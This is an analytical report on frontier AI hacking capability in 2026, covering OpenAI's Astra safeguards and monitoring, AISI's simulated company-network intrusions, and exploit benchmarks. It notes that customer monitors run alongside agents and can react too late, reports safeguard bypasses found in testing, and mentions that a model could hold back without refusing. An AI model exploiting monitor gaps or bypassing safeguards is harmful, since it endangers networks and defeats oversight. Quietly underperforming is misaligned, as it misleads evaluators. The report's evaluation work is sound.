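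OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls while it was still deciding whether Astra was Critical. It had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Whether it kept that promise depends on whether the interim controls count as adequate safeguards.

Inside the company, OpenAI now encrypts saved copies of Astra and restricts who can use them. New versions must pass alignment tests before staff can use them widely. Whenever Astra uses tools, an automated monitor checks its reasoning and actions and can alert people who can stop it. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they should pause the work.

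OpenAI uses a similar monitor for customers, but it runs alongside the agent instead of approving each action first, so an agent could do harm before the monitor stops it. The monitor also can't automatically pause some kinds of API requests.

To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick models into helping with hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI had designed the attempts to defeat earlier models. Four outside companies found no bypasses that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure of the safeguards. In its own searches, OpenAI found some bypasses that produced help with exploits, and it added protections against them.

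At launch, the public version of Astra could review code for flaws and fix them, but it refused to write exploits. In OpenAI's tests of defensive work, Astra with standard access completed 2.4% of tasks that required a demonstration exploit. With Daybreak Blue, the programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92% of them, and all the tasks that involved finding, analysing or patching flaws. OpenAI also restricts large-scale searches for flaws by people outside its access programmes, so it does not treat finding flaws as always harmless.

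On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model for vetted users. The model was trained specifically to find flaws and confirm that attackers could exploit them, while staying within limits the researcher sets.

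## From a working exploit to a whole intrusion

A working exploit gives an attacker control of one program, or sometimes one computer. Breaking into an organisation takes many more steps, some of which don't involve an exploit. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tests this longer task by having models attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest network in every run they completed, although no security team was defending it. Attacks recorded outside the laboratory have so far been much less sophisticated.

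### What an exploit leaves undone

An attacker who wants a company's research data will rarely find it on the first machine they control. They must learn what else is on the network, gain permission to use it, move from machine to machine, find the data and copy it out. They often must also stay unnoticed and keep their access while people restart and repair the machines. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes real attacks as chains of dozens of steps that can take human experts hours, days or weeks.

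An attacker can't plan a whole intrusion in advance, because each machine reveals more about the network and may rule out their intended route. They also can't rehearse it properly. They can practise a browser exploit on their own copy of the browser until it works, but they have to learn about a company's network during the attack, when each failed attempt gives someone a chance to notice. A score that counts only the best of several attempts is therefore a poor guide to how a model would do on a network that people are watching.

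An organisation is in one respect an easier target than a program, because the attacker can choose any route in, including one that needs no exploit. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. In most cases they used basic methods, such as logging in with exposed passwords or keys. A model that is bad at writing exploits could still break into a badly protected organisation.

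### Good at the parts, worse at the whole

Models can do well on separate hacking tasks and still fail when they have to combine them. In tests that Irregular ran for OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 94% of short network attack tasks and 85% of short tasks on finding and exploiting flaws, but its success rate on long attack scenarios was 27%. Occasional failures at individual steps could explain a drop of that size. A model that succeeds at each of 12 independent steps 90% of the time would complete all 12 only about 28% of the time.

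However, Astra scored 100% on both sets of short tasks and only 59% on the long scenarios, so errors on these kinds of tasks can't explain its results. The scenarios must have included harder steps or required something else, perhaps choosing between routes or avoiding detection, that Astra managed only about half the time.

AISI found a similar difference. It gives models a set of self-contained hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. From the results it calculates a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

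GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview then did so well that AISI could no longer measure their time horizons precisely. The set has six tasks that would take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. GPT-5.5 solved the sixth every time once AISI removed a limit on how much text it could process. But GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts at a simulated attack on a whole network, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours.

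### The first simulated networks

That network is called The Last Ones. The attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The agent starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. (A token is a unit of text, usually a short word or part of a word.)

In April, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Given these figures, Mythos Preview's seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly above Opus 4.6's overall average. Mythos Preview's main advantage may have been getting past some obstacle around the middle of the attack, after which it could usually finish.

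Mythos Preview at first failed to complete AISI's other network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Cooling Tower has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, so the number of steps is not a good measure of difficulty. The model got stuck in the network's ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial equipment. AISI therefore did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

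In May, AISI reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The increase from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, since a difference at least that large would occur about 37% of the time if the two versions were equally good. Completing Cooling Tower for the first time is perhaps better evidence of improvement.

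Both the models and their token budgets limited these results. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so AISI expected larger budgets to bring more successes. It also warned that the results could not show whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

### Zero Energy

AISI built its next network, Zero Energy, to be much harder. It represents the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices and, unlike AISI's earlier networks, has no weak route deliberately left for models to find.

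AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time per success | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth run, but an unrelated fault in the test equipment cut it short. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Cost figures are estimates of what AISI would pay to use the model, so they exclude building the network and setting up the test.

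Twelve successes in a row don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed. A model with a 78% chance of success on each run would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time. But even a 78% success rate would be far more consistent than anything Mythos Preview achieved on The Last Ones, where the defences were much weaker.

GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The results therefore show a large difference between the models under the same conditions, but don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol could never succeed.

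An AI agent can have a low success rate on individual flaws and a high one on a network that contains many possible weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on only 31.5% to 39% of its attempts at exploiting recent browser flaws, but it succeeded every time against the whole network in Zero Energy. In the browser test, it had to attack a particular, very well-defended program, usually through a flaw that OpenAI had chosen. In Zero Energy, it could try one route after another and needed only one that worked.

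AISI was particularly struck by what it called the two models' "original and experimental security research", in which they formed theories about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier networks. Agents that failed in *CyberBinGym* often held on to theories after the evidence contradicted them, so the ability to test and drop a theory may be an important part of what changed.

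Thesis9 points out that AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy network. Some news coverage compared those five months with the fastest run, which took five hours, but that comparison doesn't show how much faster the model is than a human attacker. AISI has not published a time for human experts on Zero Energy.

### What the test left out

AISI tested both Astra models with their hacking safeguards off, using a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says it then launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra checks on people who want broader access. The results therefore show what the model can do, which is what a capability threshold is based on, rather than what a member of the public could get it to do.

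A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started with a foothold in the network. This has little effect on comparisons with The Last Ones, where the models also started inside, but it makes the result less informative about whether Astra could break into a similar company from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

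The test's most important omission is probably a security team. Zero Energy had automatic defences, but nobody was watching for attacks or responding to them. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs took more than 15 hours, which might have given a team time to spot and stop the attack. However, many companies have nobody watching overnight, and a model told to avoid detection might behave more carefully. AISI says the test can't show whether the models could stay hidden, keep their access or cause real damage.

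Other differences from a real company make the test easier in some ways and harder in others. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker has less to search but also fewer ways in and no employees to deceive. The models had no internet access, so they could not look up information or download tools that might have helped. Thesis9 reports that AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" on the models' abilities.

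### Does it support the Critical rating?

AISI says its results support OpenAI's Critical rating because they show the Astra models meeting the attack condition. OpenAI says this condition requires a model to carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" against hardened targets when told only the goal.

This is strong evidence that the models can plan an attack and find new routes. AISI hadn't planted a route through the network, and the models repeatedly found their own without human help. The description of the network as "hardened" also seems accurate, since security experts helped design and review its defences. However, it is only one network, and a company with a good security team would be better protected.

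"End-to-end" is harder to justify. Because of the setup error, the models skipped at least part of getting in, and the test did not require them to hide or to do damage once they had succeeded. On a strict reading, AISI tested only the middle of an attack, though the middle includes most of the steps that need planning and adaptation. Other tests have shown that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws, which is one way to get in.

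AISI's result is still valuable support for the rating. OpenAI's own evidence was weakest for the word "many" in the exploit condition, and the attack condition doesn't contain that word. OpenAI also chose and ran most of its own tests, whereas AISI is a government body.

Zero Energy doesn't yet show where the line between High and Critical falls. The one High model AISI tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, always failed, and the two Critical models always succeeded. AISI hasn't reported a result for GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High in September. It also hasn't tested other companies' models on the network, though it plans to.

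### What attackers have done so far

These capabilities could lead to a wave of AI-driven attacks on newly found flaws, and officials at the NCSC have been watching for one. In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but Martin reported that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. That was still true at the start of November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), although by then large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

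The security firm VulnCheck reported in July 2026 that attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws that AI had discovered. Google reported that year that criminals had been preparing to use an exploit made with AI, so at least some attackers have begun to use models to make exploits.

On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by people using AI agents with software designed for authorised security testing. The attackers ran this software with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. But the NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would have lacked (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

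The two November reports can both be right, though they seem to conflict. The first concerned whether attackers were exploiting more flaws as AI helped developers find more, and the second whether attackers were using AI in their attacks. Attackers can use AI to exploit old weaknesses faster and against more organisations. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC similarly expects attackers to keep their existing goals but pursue them faster, more efficiently and at greater scale.

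### Why low recorded use doesn't measure ability

A figure such as VulnCheck's 1% is not a success rate, because attackers have not tried to exploit every flaw that AI has found, and probably have not tried most of them. In *CyberBinGym*, by contrast, GPT-5.6 tried to exploit all 100 flaws and succeeded on 20%.

The sample is also likely to favour flaws that attackers can't use for long. The public usually learns that AI found a flaw from a researcher or developer, who normally tries to get it fixed before announcing it. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has good reason to keep it secret. If the attacker later uses it, investigators may be unable to tell that AI was involved.

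The percentage of flaws exploited can fall while attacks increase. Suppose attackers exploit 10 of 1,000 flaws found by AI in one year, and 20 of 4,000 in the next. The number of exploited flaws has doubled, but the share has dropped from 1% to 0.5% because developers found four times as many flaws. This is a realistic concern, given that the Linux kernel project is fixing over a thousand flaws in a month.

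Attackers also choose whichever working method takes the least time and money. Someone who can get in with an exposed password or an old flaw doesn't need to spend hours and hundreds of dollars on a new exploit. The NCSC's finding that recent attacks used no new weaknesses is what one would expect if attackers had weak models, or if they had strong models but found most victims easy to attack without a new exploit.

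Most attackers probably don't have the strongest models. OpenAI lets only vetted users write exploits with Astra, and models that anyone can download have tended to be several months behind. Recorded attacks therefore partly reflect the models attackers could get some months ago. The records are delayed further because victims may take a long time to discover an intrusion, and some never do.

Recorded attacks are therefore a poor test of whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A developer can't cite a year with few recorded attacks as evidence that its model is harmless. The rise in AI-assisted attacks since September also doesn't show that the models criminals use can exploit hardened software, because the attackers didn't need that skill.

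Recorded attacks are more useful for deciding what to protect first. With its April results, AISI recommended installing security updates, controlling access, and logging activity, all of which would help against attacks that use old weaknesses. Zero Energy followed many such practices and the Astra models still compromised it, so organisations with valuable secrets will also need people or systems that can spot an intruder and respond within hours. After the Zero Energy results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI had changed the risks for every organisation. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, says defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and he expects AI-assisted attacks to grow while automated defences struggle to keep up.

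## Whether reliability, feedback or planning explains the gap

Exploiting a flaw takes more steps than triggering it, so there are more chances for a small error to ruin the attempt. A simple calculation based on this reproduces much of the gap between finding and exploiting flaws, but not all. Models tend to fail at particular obstacles and on particular flaws, which random errors would not cause. Poor feedback and poor planning probably contribute too, but no test so far has varied either one while keeping everything else the same.

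### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent must get all *n* steps of a task right. If each step has the same independent chance *p* of success, the agent completes the task with probability *p*^*n*. Over 20 steps, the completion rate is 12% when *p* is 90% and 67% when *p* is 98%, so a small gain per step can look like a sudden leap in ability.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to work out how many steps an agent can take before its chance of finishing falls to *s*:

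*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

With 90% reliability per step, an agent has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% the task can have about 69 steps, and at 99.9% about 693. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show in a short test, although it lets the agent finish tasks ten times as long with the same probability.

The formula also produces a gap between finding and exploiting flaws. If a trigger takes 5 steps and an exploit takes 40, an agent that gets 95% of steps right would complete 77% of triggers and 13% of exploits. At 99%, it would complete 95% of triggers and 67% of exploits, so exploiting would improve much more than triggering.

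Published results allow a rough check of whether reliability explains the gap. If an exploit takes *m* times as many steps as a trigger, and every step is equally likely to fail, the exploit rate should equal the trigger rate to the power *m*. In CyberBinGym, GPT-5.6 recovered 88% of the flaws and completed exploits on 20% of the tasks, which makes *m* about 12.6. Claude Opus 5 recovered 85%, so with the same *m* its exploit rate should be about 13%. The table repeats this calculation for other tests, using the stronger model's results to predict the weaker model's exploit rate.

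| Test | Stronger model: triggers, exploits | Weaker model: triggers | Exploits predicted | Exploits completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberBinGym, 100 tasks | GPT-5.6: 88, 20 | Opus 5: 85 | 13 | 6 |
| Firefox patches, 18 flaws | Mythos Preview: 14, 8 | Opus 4.8: 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Windows patches, 21 flaws | Mythos Preview: 18, 8 | Opus 4.8: 15 | 3 | 0 |
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws | Mythos Preview: 37, 18 | GPT-5.5: 27 | 1 | 0 |

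The formula correctly predicts that a modest lead at triggering becomes a large lead at exploiting. But the weaker model did worse than predicted every time, with 8 exploits in total instead of about 21. The numbers are small, and a trigger rate is a crude measure of how reliably a model performs each step. Still, the shortfall suggests that the weaker models lacked something besides consistency.

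### Time horizons and the constant failure rate

Testers rarely know how many steps a task has, so they often measure its length by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of success. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, runs each agent several times on each task, and fits a curve that relates success to human time.

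Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. A long task must be one connected piece of work, so METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents succeed less often at longer tasks because they have a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. The success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, so doubling the length would square the chance of success. A 90% chance, for example, would become 81%.

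Under this rule, a model's 80% horizon should be 32% as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That ratio is 25%, which matches the prediction within the margin of error. Ord thought the failure rate would be constant if long tasks consist of many subtasks, failure at any one of them ruins the whole task, and agents rarely recover from mistakes. This account explains the gap by reliability alone.

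Ord later changed position. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted another researcher's evidence that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds. The revised formula for the chance of success on a task of length *t*, for a model with a 50% horizon of *T*, is:

0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*k*)

A *k* of 1 means the failure rate is constant, and a *k* below 1 means it falls. Every AI model in the data had a *k* below 1, typically about 0.6, while the figure for people was about 0.37.

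| Length of task | Success with a constant failure rate | Success with *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% |
| Half the horizon | 71% | 63% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% |

Each time a model's horizon doubles, a given task moves up one row in the table. With a constant failure rate, three doublings would raise success on the hardest task from 6% to 71%. With *k* = 0.6, the same three doublings would raise it from 20% to 63%, a large but less abrupt improvement.

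A falling failure rate could mean that an agent that gets through the early steps has understood the task. It could also result from averaging across tasks. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling rate overall, even if the rate is constant within each task.

METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that averaging across tasks matters a lot. On tasks close to its 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six attempts per task, and if each attempt had been a coin toss, only about 3% of the tasks would have produced six successes or six failures. GPT-5 therefore had a 50% success rate mostly because it could do some tasks and not others, rather than because it made random mistakes on all of them.

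### Time horizons for hacking

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months it estimated for METR's horizon for software tasks. Leaving out any single model kept the cyber estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at about three hours.

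These similar rates suggest that models are getting better at hacking largely because they are getting better at long software tasks in general. But they provide little evidence about the gap between finding and exploiting flaws, because AISI's tasks require both and AISI reports a single time horizon for the two combined.

Estimates for the longest tasks are also uncertain. In its updated task collection, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The length of task that models can complete with very high reliability is even harder to estimate. Ord notes that two curves fit METR's data about equally well, but their estimates of the task length at 99% reliability differ by a factor of 20.

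### Failing with the right plan

An agent can fail at a long task even when it has no planning to do. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. In each turn, a model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The model had all the knowledge it needed in the dictionary and its plan in the words, so it only had to carry out the plan correctly.

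Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the small open models tested, fell below 50% accuracy on the total within 15 turns.

The models also made more mistakes per turn as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of a model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors there were, the worse the model's next answers were. Larger models had this problem too, but models trained to reason before answering did not. Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy or better, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

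Sinha and colleagues found that the failure rate rises as a model works through one repetitive task. This is compatible with the falling rate that Ord accepted, because Ord compared success across many tasks of different lengths and difficulties.

Agents in CyberBinGym stuck to theories that the evidence had contradicted. The experiment offers a possible explanation other than bad planning. An agent's earlier mistakes stay in its record and may make later ones more likely. This effect is probably weaker in agents that reason before acting, as those in the exploitation tests generally do.

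Nobody has published a comparable experiment on exploits that gives some agents a correct plan and has others make their own. Such an experiment looks feasible, because the Linux kernel flaws that Google's programme contributed to ExploitGym came with working exploits and detailed write-ups, which testers could use to prepare a plan. If agents with the plan still failed as often as those without it, planning would not be the main obstacle.

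### Models do not fail evenly

An agent with the same chance of failing on every turn should fail about equally often in two equally long parts of a task. ExploitBench offers roughly this comparison. Mythos Preview's average times to reach each stage suggest that it needed about 76 turns to get from the flawed code to control inside the V8 sandbox, and about 67 more to get outside it. The table uses Lee and Brumley's counts of individual runs.

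| Model | From the flawed code to control inside the sandbox | From control inside to access outside |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 99 of 123 runs (80%) | 41 of 99 runs (41%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 31 of 121 runs (26%) | 2 of 31 runs (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 of 122 runs (20%) | 0 of 24 runs (0%) |

If its failure rate had stayed constant, Mythos Preview would have got outside the sandbox in about 83% of the runs where it had control inside, twice the actual share. The other two models fell even further short of their earlier success rates. They had not simply run out of turns. GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox after 155 turns on average, not much later than Mythos Preview's 139, which left it almost half of its 300 turns.

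The steps needed to get past the sandbox may well be harder, each with a lower chance of success, as a supporter of the reliability explanation could argue. But random failures would be spread across the flaws, and these were not. Mythos Preview gained control inside the sandbox on 35 flaws. If its 41 later successes had been scattered at random among the 99 runs, about 27 of those flaws would have had at least one success, but only 21 did.

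The evidence is rough, because each flaw had at most three runs and Lee and Brumley scored each ability separately. But it resembles METR's result for GPT-5, in that the model could do some tasks fairly consistently and seemed unable to do others.

### How much feedback matters

ExploitBench gave every model the same unlimited feedback. The grading software reported which abilities each submission had shown, but not why an attempt had failed. Under these conditions, Mythos Preview completed exploits for 18 flaws and the public models completed none, so a lack of feedback can't explain the difference.

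Poor feedback might still explain why exploiting flaws was harder than triggering them for all the models. A crash confirms that the agent has triggered a flaw, but a failed attempt to escape the sandbox may look the same whether the agent was one small correction away from success or had the wrong idea. A strong model would cope better with poor feedback, but it would still benefit from more feedback.

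Wijayadi and colleagues found that the repaired program in CyberBinGym's experiment both locates the flaw and lets the agent check its trigger, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of feedback. Testers could isolate it by letting an agent run the repaired program but not inspect it. That experiment would still mostly measure feedback about triggers. Testing feedback about exploits would require grading software that reports why an attempt failed.

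Linux kernel flaws were the hardest for most models in ExploitGym, and agents got little information after a kernel crash. But Wang and colleagues give several other reasons for this difficulty, including differences between kernel versions that force an attacker to adapt each exploit. Poor feedback also can't easily explain why the two best models' success rates fell by such different amounts between ordinary programs and the kernel. GPT-5.5 exploited 14% of flaws in ordinary programs and 11% of kernel flaws, while Mythos Preview exploited 21% and 6%.

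Anthropic's tests on patches add to the doubt. Mythos Preview exploited 8 of 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, nearly the same share as the 8 of 18 it exploited in Firefox's JavaScript engine.

### The case for planning

Some failures clearly involve bad decisions. In ExploitGym, Opus 4.7 often judged a flaw unexploitable and stopped in less time than its successful runs took. In ExploitBench, reminders to continue raised the average cost of an Opus 4.7 run from $30 to $46, but the model gained control inside the sandbox on 12 flaws with or without them, and got outside on only one. Stopping early was not its main problem in that test. Reminders helped GPT-5.5 gain control inside the sandbox on many more flaws but did not help it get outside, so persistence is evidently useful only when an agent has something better to try.

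More time and tokens also help. Mythos Preview kept completing exploits throughout ExploitGym's six-hour runs, and in AISI's simulated network attacks, increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. But these gains could come from either good planning or many short attempts.

Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex, an older OpenAI model, describes something close to a planning failure. The model knew the individual techniques for long attack scenarios but was unreliable at ordering them and adapting them as the attack went on. Wijayadi and colleagues likewise saw unsuccessful agents persist with bad theories. Both judgements come from reading what agents did, which tends to make planning look important because any agent that fails after hours of work has spent those hours on something that didn't succeed.

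More reasoning should help an agent plan. In CyberBinGym, maximum reasoning raised GPT-5.6's recovery rate from 30% to 90% and its exploit rate from 0% to 25%. Reasoning could have helped equally at every step and still have produced the smaller gain in exploits, so the difference doesn't show that reasoning matters less for exploiting flaws. With the ratio of 12.6 from the main test, the step calculation predicts exploit rates of about 0% and 27% from those recovery rates, close to the actual results.

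That close match is partly luck. In the experiment with the repaired program, the same calculation predicts almost no exploits without it, but GPT-5.6 completed 2 in 20 tasks. More reasoning also improves more than an agent's plans, since Sinha and colleagues found that it makes models less likely to make mistakes while carrying out a plan they already have.

### Other explanations

A model may not know enough about how programs use memory or how particular defences work. This would explain why models repeatedly stop at the same obstacle, and why weaker models in ExploitBench did better on flaws in small, self-contained parts of V8. Agents in that test mostly used general techniques, so a model that knew fewer of them would have less to try.

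In CyberBinGym, GPT-5.6 used a standard tool for the late stages of exploit building on 18 tasks, including 15 of its 20 successes. Opus 5 used it on only two tasks, both of which it exploited, and Kimi K3 never used it. GPT-5.6 may have been better at finishing exploits, or it may have more often reached the stage where the tool was useful.

Impossible tasks probably account for a good part of the gap in tests built from automatically discovered crashes, but not for the differences between models. They also don't explain the error in the step calculation. If half of CyberBinGym's flaws were unexploitable, the calculation would predict about 16 exploits for Opus 5 instead of 13, which is even further from the actual 6.

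Refusals matter much less, since they hardly affected even GPT-5.4's score in ExploitGym. But a model could hold back without openly refusing, and a count of refusals would miss this.

Training may explain more of the gap. Large collections of flaws with automatic crash checks existed before ExploitGym and ExploitBench, so models may have had more practice at triggering flaws than at exploiting them. Exploitation is also hard to learn when training rewards only complete exploits, because a model learns nothing until it produces one. Lee and Brumley designed their grading software partly with training in mind, and its partial scores could reward a model for each stage of an exploit it completes.

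If this is right, feedback matters most during training, and the gap should shrink quickly once developers train models on exploits. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained to confirm that flaws are exploitable, fits this prediction. But OpenAI has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical model without that training.

### Which experiments separate the causes

Experiments that change one condition for the same model are the best evidence, but most of the changes affected more than one possible cause.

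| Change | What the experiment can show | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders to continue | Whether agents stop too early | Persistence and advice to submit work sooner |
| Adding the repaired program | Whether an update helps | Locating the flaw and checking the trigger |
| More reasoning | Whether reasoning helps | Better plans and fewer slips |
| A longer time limit | Whether time ran out | Steady progress and repeated fresh starts |
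| Repeated tries | Whether failures are consistent | Missing skill and impossible tasks |

Other evidence is only correlational. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 differ in knowledge, training and planning, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Kernels and ordinary programs also differ in several ways, so comparing them has the same problem.

Repeated attempts at the same task are the best evidence on reliability. GPT-5.6 made too few repeated attempts in CyberBinGym to show whether its failures were concentrated on particular tasks. That pattern is clearer in ExploitBench and in METR's much larger set of software tasks.

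Most plausibly, knowledge and planning largely determine which flaws a model can exploit at all, while reliability determines how often it succeeds on those. On the flaws it fully exploited in ExploitBench, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of three runs, so better reliability would have helped it even there. Better reliability would have done little for Opus 4.7, which almost never got past the sandbox. The role of feedback is less clear because nobody has properly tested its effect on exploitation.

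### Other kinds of long work

The step calculation should apply to any work where one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. AI agents could therefore improve at writing large programs or running series of experiments as suddenly as models did at exploitation, after a long period of seeming able to do only the parts. They might also do well on average but repeatedly fail at one kind of obstacle.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities useful in AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The same article says that models still fall short of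 people on work that depends on judgement.

That weakness limits what we can infer from exploitation about other work. A program could check the results of METR's earlier tasks, as it can with exploits. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

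A reliable check also makes an unreliable agent much more useful. An attacker whose agent makes 20 attempts at an exploit will know which one worked. A research team that asks an agent for 20 answers to a difficult question would still have to work out which, if any, was right.
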